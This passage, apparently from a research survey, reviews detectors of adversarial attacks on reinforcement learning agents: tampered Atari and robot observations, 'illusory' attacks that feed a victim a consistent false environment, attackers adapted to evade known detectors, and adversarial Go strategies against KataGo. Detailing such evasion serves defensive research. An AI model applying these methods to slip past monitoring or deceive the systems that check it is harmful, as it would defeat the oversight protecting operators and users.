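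Lin and colleagues trained a frame-prediction model on a million frames for each of five Atari games. They tested a detector based on it against three attacks, with half of all frames tampered with, and counted an attack only if it changed the agent's action. The detector did better than three methods from image classification, one of which measured disagreement under dropout. But the attacker didn't know about the detector, and the detector's accuracy depended heavily on how well the model predicted frames.

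*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* rebuilt the detector and tested it with larger perturbations and other attacks. The table gives the agent's average score in Pong when it responds to an alarm by taking the action it would choose for the predicted frame. A perfect score is 21, and without the defence the agent scored about −20 or −21 in every case.

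| Attack | Bound 0.01 | Bound 0.02 | Bound 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, with a new perturbation for each state | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Universal pattern, varying within each group of frames | 0.7 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Universal pattern, the same for every frame | 0.4 | 5.3 | −14.1 |
| Reused pattern, computed during the game | −19.7 | −19.7 | −20.0 |
| Reused pattern, computed before the game | −21.0 | −20.5 | −21.0 |

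None of these attacks targeted the detector. One likely cause of the failures is that the prediction model also receives tampered frames. If the same pattern appears in every frame, the model may carry it into its prediction, so that the predicted and observed frames lead to the same wrong action. Lin and colleagues expected this carry-over to be slight because the attacker designs the pattern to fool the policy, not the prediction model. Carry-over doesn't fully explain the failures, though, because the universal patterns also repeat and the defence partly withstood them.

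### Consistency over time

The 2021 work also proposes a detector of its own, AD³, which ignores the image and looks only at the agent's actions. It first estimates from normal episodes how often each action follows each other action. During play it makes the same estimate for the current episode and computes the KL divergence between the two. Suppose an agent normally follows "up" with another "up" 80% of the time, but only 30% of the time under attack. If "down" is the only other choice, the divergence is

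0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.7) = 0.53.

AD³ detected all five attacks in Pong without a miss or a false alarm. In Freeway it was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and agent. It did worse in Breakout, where an attacked agent often loses before AD³ has enough actions for a stable estimate. AD³ also assumes that the attacker tampers throughout the episode. An attacker who tampers with fewer frames could avoid the alarm, but would also do less damage.

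*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to simulated robots. An autoencoder with a memory of earlier observations reconstructs the latest one, and the detector score is the largest error in any single reading. When the score exceeds a threshold, a second network replaces the observation with an estimate of the true one.

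They tested this in five tasks, with two policies and four attacks for each. The detectors missed fewer than 4% of tampered observations and, when there was no attack, wrongly flagged at most 5% of observations. A false alarm here only replaces a good observation with a close estimate, so this false-positive rate is acceptable, though it would be too high for an alarm that stops a robot. The agents kept between 91% and 100% of their normal reward.

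### The curvature left by an attacker's search

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen don't use earlier frames at all. Their detector tests how the policy responds to small changes in the frame it has just received. Let a* be the action that the policy prefers at the received frame s, and let

J(x) = −ln π(a* | x).

J is low for images x at which the policy strongly favours a*. The detector takes a small step η in a direction based on the gradient of J, and measures how far J departs from a straight line:

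L = J(s + η) − J(s) − ∇J(s) · η.

A negative L means J curves downward. For example, J might be 0.05 at the received frame, and the value predicted from its slope 0.07 after the step. L is then −0.04 if the measured value is 0.03, and −0.002 if it is 0.068.

Tampered frames tend to have little downward curvature in J. An attacker searches near the original frame for an image at which the policy favours a wrong action, lowering J in the process. If the search runs until no small change lowers J further, J cannot curve sharply downward at that image, because a small step would then have lowered it. Training adjusts the network's weights and not the images, so ordinary frames have no such restriction. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove a version of this for attacks that reach a local minimum. Real attacks often stop earlier, but in the experiments tampered frames still gave higher values of L than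 ordinary frames, whose values were clearly negative.

For each frame, the detector computes one gradient and evaluates the policy twice. It raises an alarm when L is too many standard deviations from its average in normal play. The table shows the lowest and highest true-positive rates across seven Atari games, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4% | 100% |
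| FGSM repeated with momentum | 91.0% | 100% |
| Nesterov momentum | 86.5% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 86.0% | 99.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.3% | 98.8% |
| Elastic net | 68.7% | 94.3% |

The last two attacks explicitly minimise the size of the change while fooling the policy, and they are the hardest to detect. A detector from image classification, which measures how the odds between actions change under random noise, caught at most 12% of the Carlini–Wagner frames. The tests did not include visual foresight, so they don't show whether it works better than this detector.

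At 15 decisions a second, the rate Lin and colleagues used, a 1% false-positive rate means a false alarm about every seven seconds. A supervising program would have to combine evidence from several frames, which would work well against constant tampering but less well against an attacker who tampers only at a few critical moments.

### False observations that behave like a real environment

Predicted frames and reconstructions reveal tampering because ordinary attacks make observations inconsistent over time. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) examines attacks that avoid this inconsistency.

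They define detectability by comparing distributions over whole trajectories, meaning everything the victim observes and does in an episode. Let ρ be the distribution without an attack and ρ_ν the distribution when the attacker follows the strategy ν. An ε-illusory attack minimises the victim's reward subject to

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε,

where ε now limits the difference between the two distributions, not the size of each perturbation. At ε = 0 the attack is a perfect illusion.

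The limit holds for every detector that sees only the victim's observations and actions. If its false-positive rate is α and its true-positive rate is τ, then

α · ln(α / τ) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α) / (1 − τ)) ≤ KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν).

With a false-positive rate of 3%, a divergence of 1 nat allows a true-positive rate of at most about 69%, and 0.1 nats allows at most about 17%. Divergence adds up over independent episodes, so ten episodes of 0.1 nats each give the same limit as one episode of 1 nat. With a perfect illusion, the total divergence stays at zero over any number of episodes, so the two rates must be equal and the detector does no better than a random alarm.

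Franzmeyer and colleagues give an example with two possible states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The victim sees the state and picks an action. Without an attack, its expected reward is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the reward to 0, but the victim then sees A two-thirds of the time, so it can detect the attack over repeated episodes. A perfect illusory attacker always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The victim still sees A one-third of the time, so it can't detect the attack, but its expected reward is 1/6 instead of 0.

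In longer tasks, the attacker runs a second, imaginary environment. The victim first sees a mirror image of the true observation, which is as likely as the true one because the starting positions are symmetric. Each later observation is what the real physics would produce from the previous false observation and the victim's action. In a pole-balancing task, the victim may balance the imaginary pole perfectly while the real one falls. The attacker must know the environment's dynamics and be able to replace the entire observation.

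Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers that only approximate this, within a limit on each change. They tested both kinds against PEDM, the ensemble that predicts the next state, using a cumulative sum and a false-positive rate of about 3% per episode. The table shows the victim's average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes that raised an alarm. Hopper and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that hop and run.

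| Task | No attack | Conventional learned attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The alarm went off about as often under the perfect attack as under no attack, as the theory requires. Being undetectable made the attack slightly less damaging than the conventional attack in CartPole (96% as much damage) and far less damaging in Hopper (16%). The learned illusory attack did at least 66% as much damage as the conventional attack in every task.

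The 0% detection rate in HalfCheetah is below the false-positive rate. Training penalised the attacker for the distance between each false observation and the one predicted by the dynamics, so the false observations may have been more regular than real ones. A detector that also flagged unusually predictable episodes might catch this attack, though not a perfect illusion.

A small study with people is weaker evidence. Participants marked 34% of normal clips as suspicious, 32% of clips with an illusory attack, and 81% to 83% of clips with conventional attacks. The percentages fit nine participants, not the ten reported, and every stated margin of error is exactly a third of its percentage, which suggests a calculation error. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames. People probably noticed the conventional attacks, but the study doesn't show that they would miss an illusory one given more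 time.

Crude tampering is easy to catch in Go, because each new board must follow from the last by legal moves. An illusory attacker would report a different legal move by the opponent and then keep up a false game in which every board passes this check. The deception might end when the engine tried to play on a point already occupied on the real board. The limit on detection does not cover this kind of evidence, because it comes from outside the tampered channel. For the same reason, a second sensor that the attacker can't reach could expose a perfect illusion. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the observation channel as well as building better detectors.

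### When the attacker knows the detector

Most of the detection rates above come from tests against attackers who ignored the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) set a stricter standard for defences in general, which is to test them against adaptive attacks. The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defender has completely specified the defence, and may use everything known about it. If the defender then changes the defence, the test starts again.

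Detectors for image classification did badly by this standard. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who knew nothing about the detector, knew its general method, or knew all its parameters. Six detectors did much worse than their inventors believed even when the attacker knew nothing about them, because the attack was stronger. An attacker with full knowledge could evade all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

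The dropout detector was the hardest to evade. It caught 95% of tampered CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker didn't know about it, and 60% under Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then found that this attack was poorly suited to the detector, and a better one evaded it 98% of the time. The changes to the photographs had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

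Surviving a weak adaptive attack is therefore little evidence that a defence works. Carlini and Wagner ask developers to use the strongest known attacks, to show that an informed attacker fails, to test on more than one simple dataset, and to report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They conclude that such tests can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack made for it. Reported results for later image detectors are better. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), for example, performance fell from almost 100% to 85% at worst, but the developers ran that test themselves.

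The curvature method has had one of the more careful tests among reinforcement learning detectors. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen modified the Carlini–Wagner attack to keep L low and searched widely for its best settings. They kept only settings that preserved at least 90% of the attack's effect on the agent. The table gives true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Game | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
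|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |
| RiverRaid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |

The average detection rate falls from 86% to 63%, still much better than the odds-based detector, whose rate fell to about 1% under an adaptive attack. The remaining detection rate may reflect a real conflict between fooling the policy and keeping L low, as Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue, or it may mean that nobody has found the best attack yet, as happened with dropout.

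Xiong and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence. They report that this knowledge reduced the agent's reward by at most 28%. But in 23 of the 40 combinations of task, policy and attack, the reward went up, in one case by 63%. An informed attacker can always use the original attack, so this knowledge should never increase the agent's reward. The adaptive attacks were probably poorly optimised, so 28% is not a reliable worst case.

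Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested PEDM adaptively by adjusting the illusory attack to the detector's sensitivity in each task. Detection fell from 96–100% to less than 4%. The attackers' powers differed as well as the detectors. The curvature test required a small change to a single frame, whereas the illusory attacker could make large changes as long as they were consistent over time.

### Recent attacks on vision-based agents and robots

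Recent work gives little evidence that detectors have caught up with attacks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran two detectors on tampered frames from Pong, Seaquest and Qbert and reports that its attack evades them effectively. It measures detection as the share of tampered frames caught, which is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate.

Some newer robot controllers predict future images along with their actions, and a monitor can check whether those images look plausible. *BadWAM* (2026) considers an attacker who also targets this check, trying to spoil the robot's actions while keeping the predicted images close to normal.

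The term "illusory attack" can now refer to a weaker attack than it originally did. *CIVA* (2026), a study of agents that plan with a learned visual model, uses a version that only penalises the distance between each tampered frame and a predicted one. This makes single frames plausible but doesn't ensure that whole trajectories have the right distribution. A detector that catches this version has therefore not overcome the limit on detecting perfect illusions.

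Detection looks more promising when attackers must first learn how the environment behaves. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the time an attacker needs to learn enough for an undetectable attack with the time an agent needs to detect an attack. Its detector checks whether rewards and transitions still fit the agent's learned values, and the analysis shows that it reliably detects even intermittent attacks. This guarantee is mathematical and depends on the model's assumptions, so it doesn't give a detection rate for a camera-based robot.

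These studies use different tasks, perturbation bounds and false-positive rates, so they don't yield a single current detection rate. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents with learned world models, cites earlier evidence that apparent robustness can depend strongly on the test protocol. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) notes that existing tampering detectors don't cover attacks made through another player's behaviour.

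## Adversarial positions that look ordinary, and attackers who adapt

When an opponent creates a bad position through legal moves, the agent's observations are still accurate, so a detector has to look for something unusual in the position itself. The unusual feature might appear in surface statistics, such as stone counts and local patterns, or in the network's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when choosing a move. It might also lie only in a property that the network never learned to compute, in which case neither the statistics nor the activations would reveal it.

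### Activations under attack in simulated sports

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries for contests between simulated humanoid robots. The victims had learned by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, and each adversary trained for 20 million against a frozen victim. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker lies on the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without any contact between them. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one.

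The runner fails because of what it observes. When the team fixed the runner's observation of the blocker at a typical starting position, the runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, but it did worse against normal blockers.

The team also recorded 128 activations from the victim's network at each of 20,000 time steps. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians to activations from games against one normal opponent, then computed how likely activations from games against other opponents were under this model. The adversary produced the least likely activations, followed closely by an opponent that moved at random.

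An alarm based on this likelihood would probably go off during an attack, but it would also go off against the random opponent. That opponent won less than 1% of games in the blocking and sumo contests, so those alarms would be a nuisance. In humanoid sumo, even other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random one did. A model fitted to games against many opponents might avoid these nuisance alarms, but Gleave and colleagues did not build a detector, and their average likelihoods aren't enough to calculate a false-positive rate.

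### One stone in a ring

Wang and colleagues looked for a similar sign in Go by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, taken from a real game, changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring of stones. The change affects the score by at most one point and doesn't alter the best moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

The 2022 network has about 40 main layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. The two boards produced similar activations at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a hand-made pair, and also when the team compared the network with a later version that had trained on cyclic positions, but not in a control pair where the ring was already broken.

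Closing a ring therefore seems to affect a much smaller share of the network's activations than the humanoid attacks did, and a density score over all channels could miss it. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel contributes one number, and that in ordinary positions these numbers are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Across all 256 channels, the squared distance from the average position is then about 256, with a standard deviation of about 23. If the ring shifts three channels by three standard deviations each, the squared distance rises by 27, only slightly more than one standard deviation. For those three channels alone, the squared distance is normally about 3, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so the same rise would be obvious.

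The defender would have to know which channels to watch, and Wang and colleagues found them by studying an attack they already had. The channels can also differ between two boards without either board being unusual. If the network mistakes the ring for a safe group, the channels may take values that are common in ordinary positions with safe groups. The published comparison covers only a few positions, so it doesn't show how the channels behave in normal play.

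The channels might represent the network's estimate of who is winning rather than rings. They differed less in a pair where the ring was safe, and their sign depended on whose turn it was. An estimate of who is winning would behave the same way, since breaking a safe ring should hardly change it. If so, reading the channels would add little to the win probability. Wang and colleagues did not build a detector either, and they caution that layer 26 may not be where the error starts, because the versions trained on cyclic positions already differ clearly from older ones around layer 21.

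A probe could test more directly whether a network represents a pattern. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) froze a trained Go network and trained only a small extra output to recognise ladders, using about 1.65 million examples. The extra output can succeed only if the frozen layers already contain information about ladders. It worked better on a network with transformer layers than on a purely convolutional one. To serve as an alarm, a similar probe would have to distinguish doomed rings that the network rates as safe from rings that really are safe.

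### Why a local rule could fail on a ring

David Wu attributes the weakness to how a convolutional network moves information. Each layer combines only neighbouring points, so information about a long chain of stones has to travel along it step by step. To count the chain's liberties, the network could pass running totals in both directions. For example, if the total arriving from the east is 3 and a stone adds one liberty, the network passes 4 on to the west. At any stone, adding its own liberties to the totals from each side gives the right count, as long as the chain doesn't form a loop.

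In a ring, the totals never reach an end, so they count the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a ring has 12 stones and 4 liberties, and the totals move one stone per layer. After 24 layers, each total has gone around twice and equals 8. Together they give a count of about 16 liberties, which makes the group look very safe when it is close to capture.

Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can recognise the whole shape and self-play contains a huge number of examples. Large rings need a more complicated rule that tracks where each liberty came from, but training does little to favour such a rule while the simple one works in nearly every game.

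In 2023 Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad outline of this account. It fits his finding that KataGo's error disappears when he opens the ring, whether the ring's liberties are mostly outside it or shared with the stones inside. The activations are also consistent with it, because a count built up layer by layer would go wrong late in the network, but many other errors would also appear late. One test would be to train a probe on ordinary groups to read liberty counts from the activations, then apply it to rings. If Wu is right, its counts for the rings should be too high.

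Cyclic attacks beat the transformer agent built by Tseng and colleagues, even though it doesn't need to pass totals from stone to stone. This is evidence against part of the account, because it shows that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness. The scarcity of large rings in self-play could still explain it, since a transformer can also learn a rule that works only for ordinary groups. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a transformer much deeper than their 16-layer one would do better. They also cite a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network that was more robust to a set of cyclic positions than a similar convolutional network, but still vulnerable.

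If the network really miscounts in this way, its activations may contain no sign of the error. A ring with 4 liberties that the network counts as 16 could produce much the same activations as a group that has 16. An alarm would then need the true count from outside the network, which a conventional program can easily compute once somebody knows that liberties are the problem.

### A fatal move in a familiar shape

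The gift attack works without a rare shape. Tseng and colleagues trained it against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It won 91% of games at 512 visits after training with 6% of the compute used to train the victim.

The attack uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. Suppose the victim has one stone inside an enemy group that is otherwise dead.

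1. The victim adds a second stone next to the first, which leaves the pair with a single liberty.
2. The adversary captures both stones by playing there.
3. The victim would like to capture the adversary's new stone, but that would restore the board as it was before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
4. After the victim plays elsewhere, the adversary completes a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

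The victim has no good reason to make the first move. Tseng and colleagues note that the move would gain nothing even without the superko rule. The victim had also trained under superko rules, and its network has an input that marks the moves those rules forbid.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one of these games. The victim's win probability reached 98% by move 24, and little looks suspicious in the first hundred moves. On move 206, the victim first offered the adversary two stones to capture, which was harmless at that point, and it repeated the offer several times. After the adversary formed an eye on move 263, another such offer would let it revive its dead group, and the victim made one on move 344. The victim repeated the mistake on the other side of the board on move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

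According to Wu, similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes the superko rule irrelevant and the exchange does no harm. He also found that changing the rule doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule affects so few positions that a network can predict almost all its training games while ignoring it.

Whether the recapture repeats an earlier position depends on the order of the moves, so the same board can be harmless in one game and losing in another. A novelty score computed from the board alone gives both the same score. A score computed from hidden activations may do no better if the network doesn't use the difference in move order.

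Search is more likely to catch this mistake, because it takes only two or three moves. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo without search, but failed in several attempts when KataGo used 256 and 512 visits. Now that the attack is known, a short program could also check, before the engine plays each move, whether the move offers stones that the engine could not recapture.

### Stones that should not matter

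In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for blind spots by editing positions from recorded Go games. Their program adds one or two "meaningless" stones and tests whether an engine's value or choice of move becomes badly wrong. A stone counts as meaningless if playing it changes the win probability by at most 10 percentage points compared with passing. The examiner that checks this is KataGo with 800 simulations (visits) per move. It also receives the best move from the original position as a hint, since it could otherwise make the same mistake as the engine under test.

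The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which the program successfully attacked KataGo by adding up to two stones. An attack on the value succeeds if KataGo's estimated win probability differs from the examiner's by at least 50 percentage points. An attack on the move succeeds if KataGo's chosen move lowers the examiner's estimate by at least that much.

| Simulations per move | Value attack | Move attack |
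|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The attack counts as successful on a game if it works on any one of about 600,000 altered positions. These figures show that bad errors exist close to normal play, but they don't measure how common such errors are. Three amateur players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of 100 sampled cases. They could recognise every mistaken move the network made alone, but only 70% of those it made with search.

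A score based on local patterns would probably miss these boards, because one or two stray stones inside settled territory change few patterns. The move history is more informative. Lan and colleagues found that the network relies heavily on the most recent move. Averaging its policy over two orderings of the same recent moves lowered the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%.

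The difference between the two orders could serve as a detector score, like the spread over rotated boards. The order of past moves seldom affects who is winning, although the gift attack is an exception. The score would probably miss cyclic attacks, because the ring is the same whichever stone came first.

### Hardened networks and retrained adversaries

No published Go adversary seems to have been trained to avoid triggering an alarm. The closest evidence comes from new adversaries that researchers trained against versions of KataGo that had been retrained to remove the weakness.

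Since mid-December 2022, KataGo has started some of its self-play games, at first about 0.08%, from positions based on the cyclic attack. Wu chose these by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variants. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against a new network playing without search.

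Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about 1,155 days of computing on a V100 chip, and it began to win again. The ring had moved from a corner to the middle of one side. The further training also reduced the adversary's win rate against the 2022 network from 97.3% to 55.8%.

Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later networks. Retraining the adversary raised its win rate against the December 2023 network from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence. They also ran a more intensive defence of their own, in nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then the adversary trained against the improved victim.

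| Defended network | New attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring on one side of the board | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | Ring around a distinctive inner group | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% at 512 visits |
| May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a small diamond of stones | 42% at 65,536 visits |
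| After nine rounds | Long ring with many stones open to capture | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Opening passes, then a ring | 91.5% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

With enough search, each victim in the nine rounds usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, but the next adversary found another ring. People hardly notice the differences between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend against, but networks that had learned to handle one variant did not reliably handle the next. Wu points out that rings can vary in size, eyes, liberties and surrounding groups, in an enormous number of combinations, and that an adversary tends to settle on the first one that works. A detector trained on known cyclic games could also fail on new variants.

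The strangest parts of an adversary's play may also be the easiest to drop. The adversary that opens with passes doesn't place a stone until move 9, which any monitor could flag. Changing one KataGo setting also defeats it. But according to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, training against the other setting would probably have produced a different adversary.

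In the humanoid contests, extra training lowered the adversarial blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a new blocker then won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner instead of confusing it. An activation alarm might have less to detect in this attack, since physical contact is normal in the contest.

The latest KataGo network with a published attack seems to be the one from May 2024. KataGo's training site announced a very strong new large network on 8 April 2026, but no one appears to have published a test of it against a newly trained adversary. The lack of a known attack is little evidence that the new network is safe, because finding a new variant of the attack has usually required training an adversary against the specific network.

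### How far the comparison carries over to alarms

In one respect, a detector's task is easier than a hardened player's. It only has to raise an alarm while a move that saves the ring still exists, not find that move. The adversary must also keep the detector's score low while winning, and these aims may conflict. For example, the curvature detector for tampered frames still caught 63% of them on average when attackers knew about it.

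In another respect the detector's task is harder than the player's, because a player can survive by being careful everywhere, whereas a detector that flags positions indiscriminately produces constant false alarms. Wang and colleagues think an early version of KataGo often escaped one attack because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, and some happened to save the threatened group.

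Adversaries in these experiments also learned the result of every game and could query the victim's network. An attacker who cannot see whether an alarm has gone off would have less to learn from. The defeats of hardened networks are weaker evidence about signals that nobody has trained on attacks, such as the spread of playouts.

### Training an adversary against the alarm

A direct test would begin by extending the comparison proposed for KataGo's error heads to every signal. It should include several kinds of adversarial game, including the gift attack, and the matched ordinary games should include some against beginners and some with large, safe rings. Games that the adversary lost are also useful. Wang and colleagues examined ten of these, and in each one the adversary had built a ring or a shape one stone short of a ring, so a detector that only recognises the adversary's style would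 flag these games too.

Someone then has to mark the last position from which the victim could still have won each adversarial game. More search can't reliably identify it. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on five positions that the victim could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits.

The tester should fix the thresholds before scoring any attack. With 999 ordinary games, the tester would take the highest detector score from each game and use the 990th smallest of these scores as the threshold, which limits false alarms to 1% of similar games on average.

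Next, the tester freezes the detector and retrains the adversary, penalizing it for setting off the alarm. The simplest rule counts a game as a loss for the adversary if the alarm goes off before the victim's win probability falls below 50%. This is slightly too strict on the adversary, since the last few alarms before that point would come too late to help the victim, but the program can apply the rule without an expert. The adversary's search would need access to the detector score as well as the victim's network.

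If the original attack sets off the alarm in every game, the adversary loses every game and has little to learn from. Training could start with a high threshold and lower it in steps to the fixed one, as Wang and colleagues raised the victim's strength in steps. A control adversary should train for just as long without the penalty. If only the control learns to win, the difference is due to the alarm, but if neither adversary does, we learn nothing about the alarm.

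The main result should be the share of all games that the adversary wins without an alarm in time. These invented figures show why the true-positive rate isn't enough:

| Adversary | Games won | Won games with an alarm in time | Undetected wins, as a share of all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |
| Retrained, and the alarm fails | 85% | 10% | 76.5% |
| Retrained, and the alarm holds | 20% | 60% | 8% |

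The defence has held up fairly well in the last row. Its true-positive rate on winning attacks has dropped from 95% to 60%, but the adversary has had to give up most of its wins to avoid detection.

The tester should repeat the retraining from several starting points. If an adversary gets no undetected wins in 300 games, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%, and this limit applies only to that adversary. Against the victim hardened over nine rounds, two adversaries won 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits, while another won 42% at 65,536 visits. A tester who had trained only one of the two weaker adversaries could have concluded that moderate search was enough to make the victim safe.

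## What theory says can and cannot be detected

A detector that works against several retrained adversaries may still fail against the next one. A theorem could rule out such a failure, but only by making assumptions about the inputs the detector will receive.

Suppose that inputs are whole numbers, and that ten training draws have produced ten different numbers between 1 and 1,000, none of them 700. In one possible world, all 1,000 numbers are normal and equally common, and foreign inputs, meaning those from some other distribution, are all above 1,000. In another, only 500 of the numbers are normal, including the ten drawn, and these are equally common. Foreign inputs come from the other 500, which include 700. Ten draws would all differ with a probability of 96% in the first world and 91% in the second, so the lack of repeats barely helps to tell the two worlds apart. A detector should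 accept 700 in the first world and flag it in the second, but it has the same training data in both, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one.

More data would solve this particular problem. After 10,000 draws, nearly every normal number would have appeared at least once, and the detector could flag any number that had not. Go has far too many positions for self-play to cover nearly all of them.

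### When normal and foreign inputs overlap

Fang, Li and colleagues turned this into a general theory in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In the simplest version, the learner gets n normal examples and no foreign ones. It then faces a mixture in which an unknown share α of the inputs is foreign. The risk of a detector h is

R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h),

where R_in is the share of normal inputs that it flags and R_out the share of foreign inputs that it accepts. Detection is learnable over a set of possible worlds if some learning method comes within ε(n) of the best available detector's risk, on average, in every one of those worlds, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

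Overlap between normal and foreign inputs can make it impossible to learn the best detector. Suppose one position accounts for 20% of normal inputs and 50% of foreign ones, and all other inputs are easy to tell apart. If a fraction α of inputs is foreign, accepting the shared position gives a risk of 0.5α, and flagging it gives 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better when 10% of inputs are foreign (0.05 against 0.18), and flagging is better when 60% are (0.08 against 0.30). The training data contain no information about α, so no learning method can make the right choice in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over all possible worlds for any class containing at least two different detectors.

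The argument depends on α being unknown. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) points out that a learner that is given α can sometimes succeed despite the overlap.

### No score beats chance against every alternative

Knowing the distribution of normal play exactly would not be enough either. Suppose positions A and B each make up 25% of normal play and both get a detector score of 0.3, while C makes up the other 50% and scores 0.7. A foreign source that produces A half the time and C half the time has the same distribution of scores as normal play. The true-positive rate then equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

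Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that such a source exists for any score that gives different inputs the same value often enough. Scores for Go positions do this very often, as with the two 9-by-9 boards that have identical local patterns. A score that gives A and B different values would detect this source but would miss others.

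The proof covers only decisions about one input at a time. Over a longer sequence of inputs, the absence of B would reveal the source, because the chance of 20 normal inputs with no B is only 0.3%.

For a single known foreign distribution, the best possible score is an input's probability in normal play divided by its probability under that distribution. Zhang and colleagues observe that a wrong model of normal data can therefore outperform a perfect one, if its errors happen to make its scores resemble this ratio. For the same reason, a defender who knows which attack to expect is in a much better position than one trying to detect anything unusual.

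*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the first impossibility result also applies to AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on α. When several foreign distributions are possible, the best ordering of inputs for one may not be the best for another.

### Conditions under which detection becomes learnable

The detector in the opening example fails even though normal and foreign inputs don't overlap in either world, so a lack of overlap isn't enough. The 2022 work proved a general version of this for classes of detectors with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, but not in out-of-distribution detection.

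Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened the result by showing that, for continuous inputs, it holds whatever detectors the learner may use, even if the amount of data needed is allowed to depend on the unknown distribution. They call this weaker requirement non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size to work for every distribution in the set.

Their positive results rely on a cautious rule, which is to accept an input only if it could not be foreign in any world that fits the training data. How much the rule accepts depends on what the learner may assume:

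| Assumption | What the rule accepts | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
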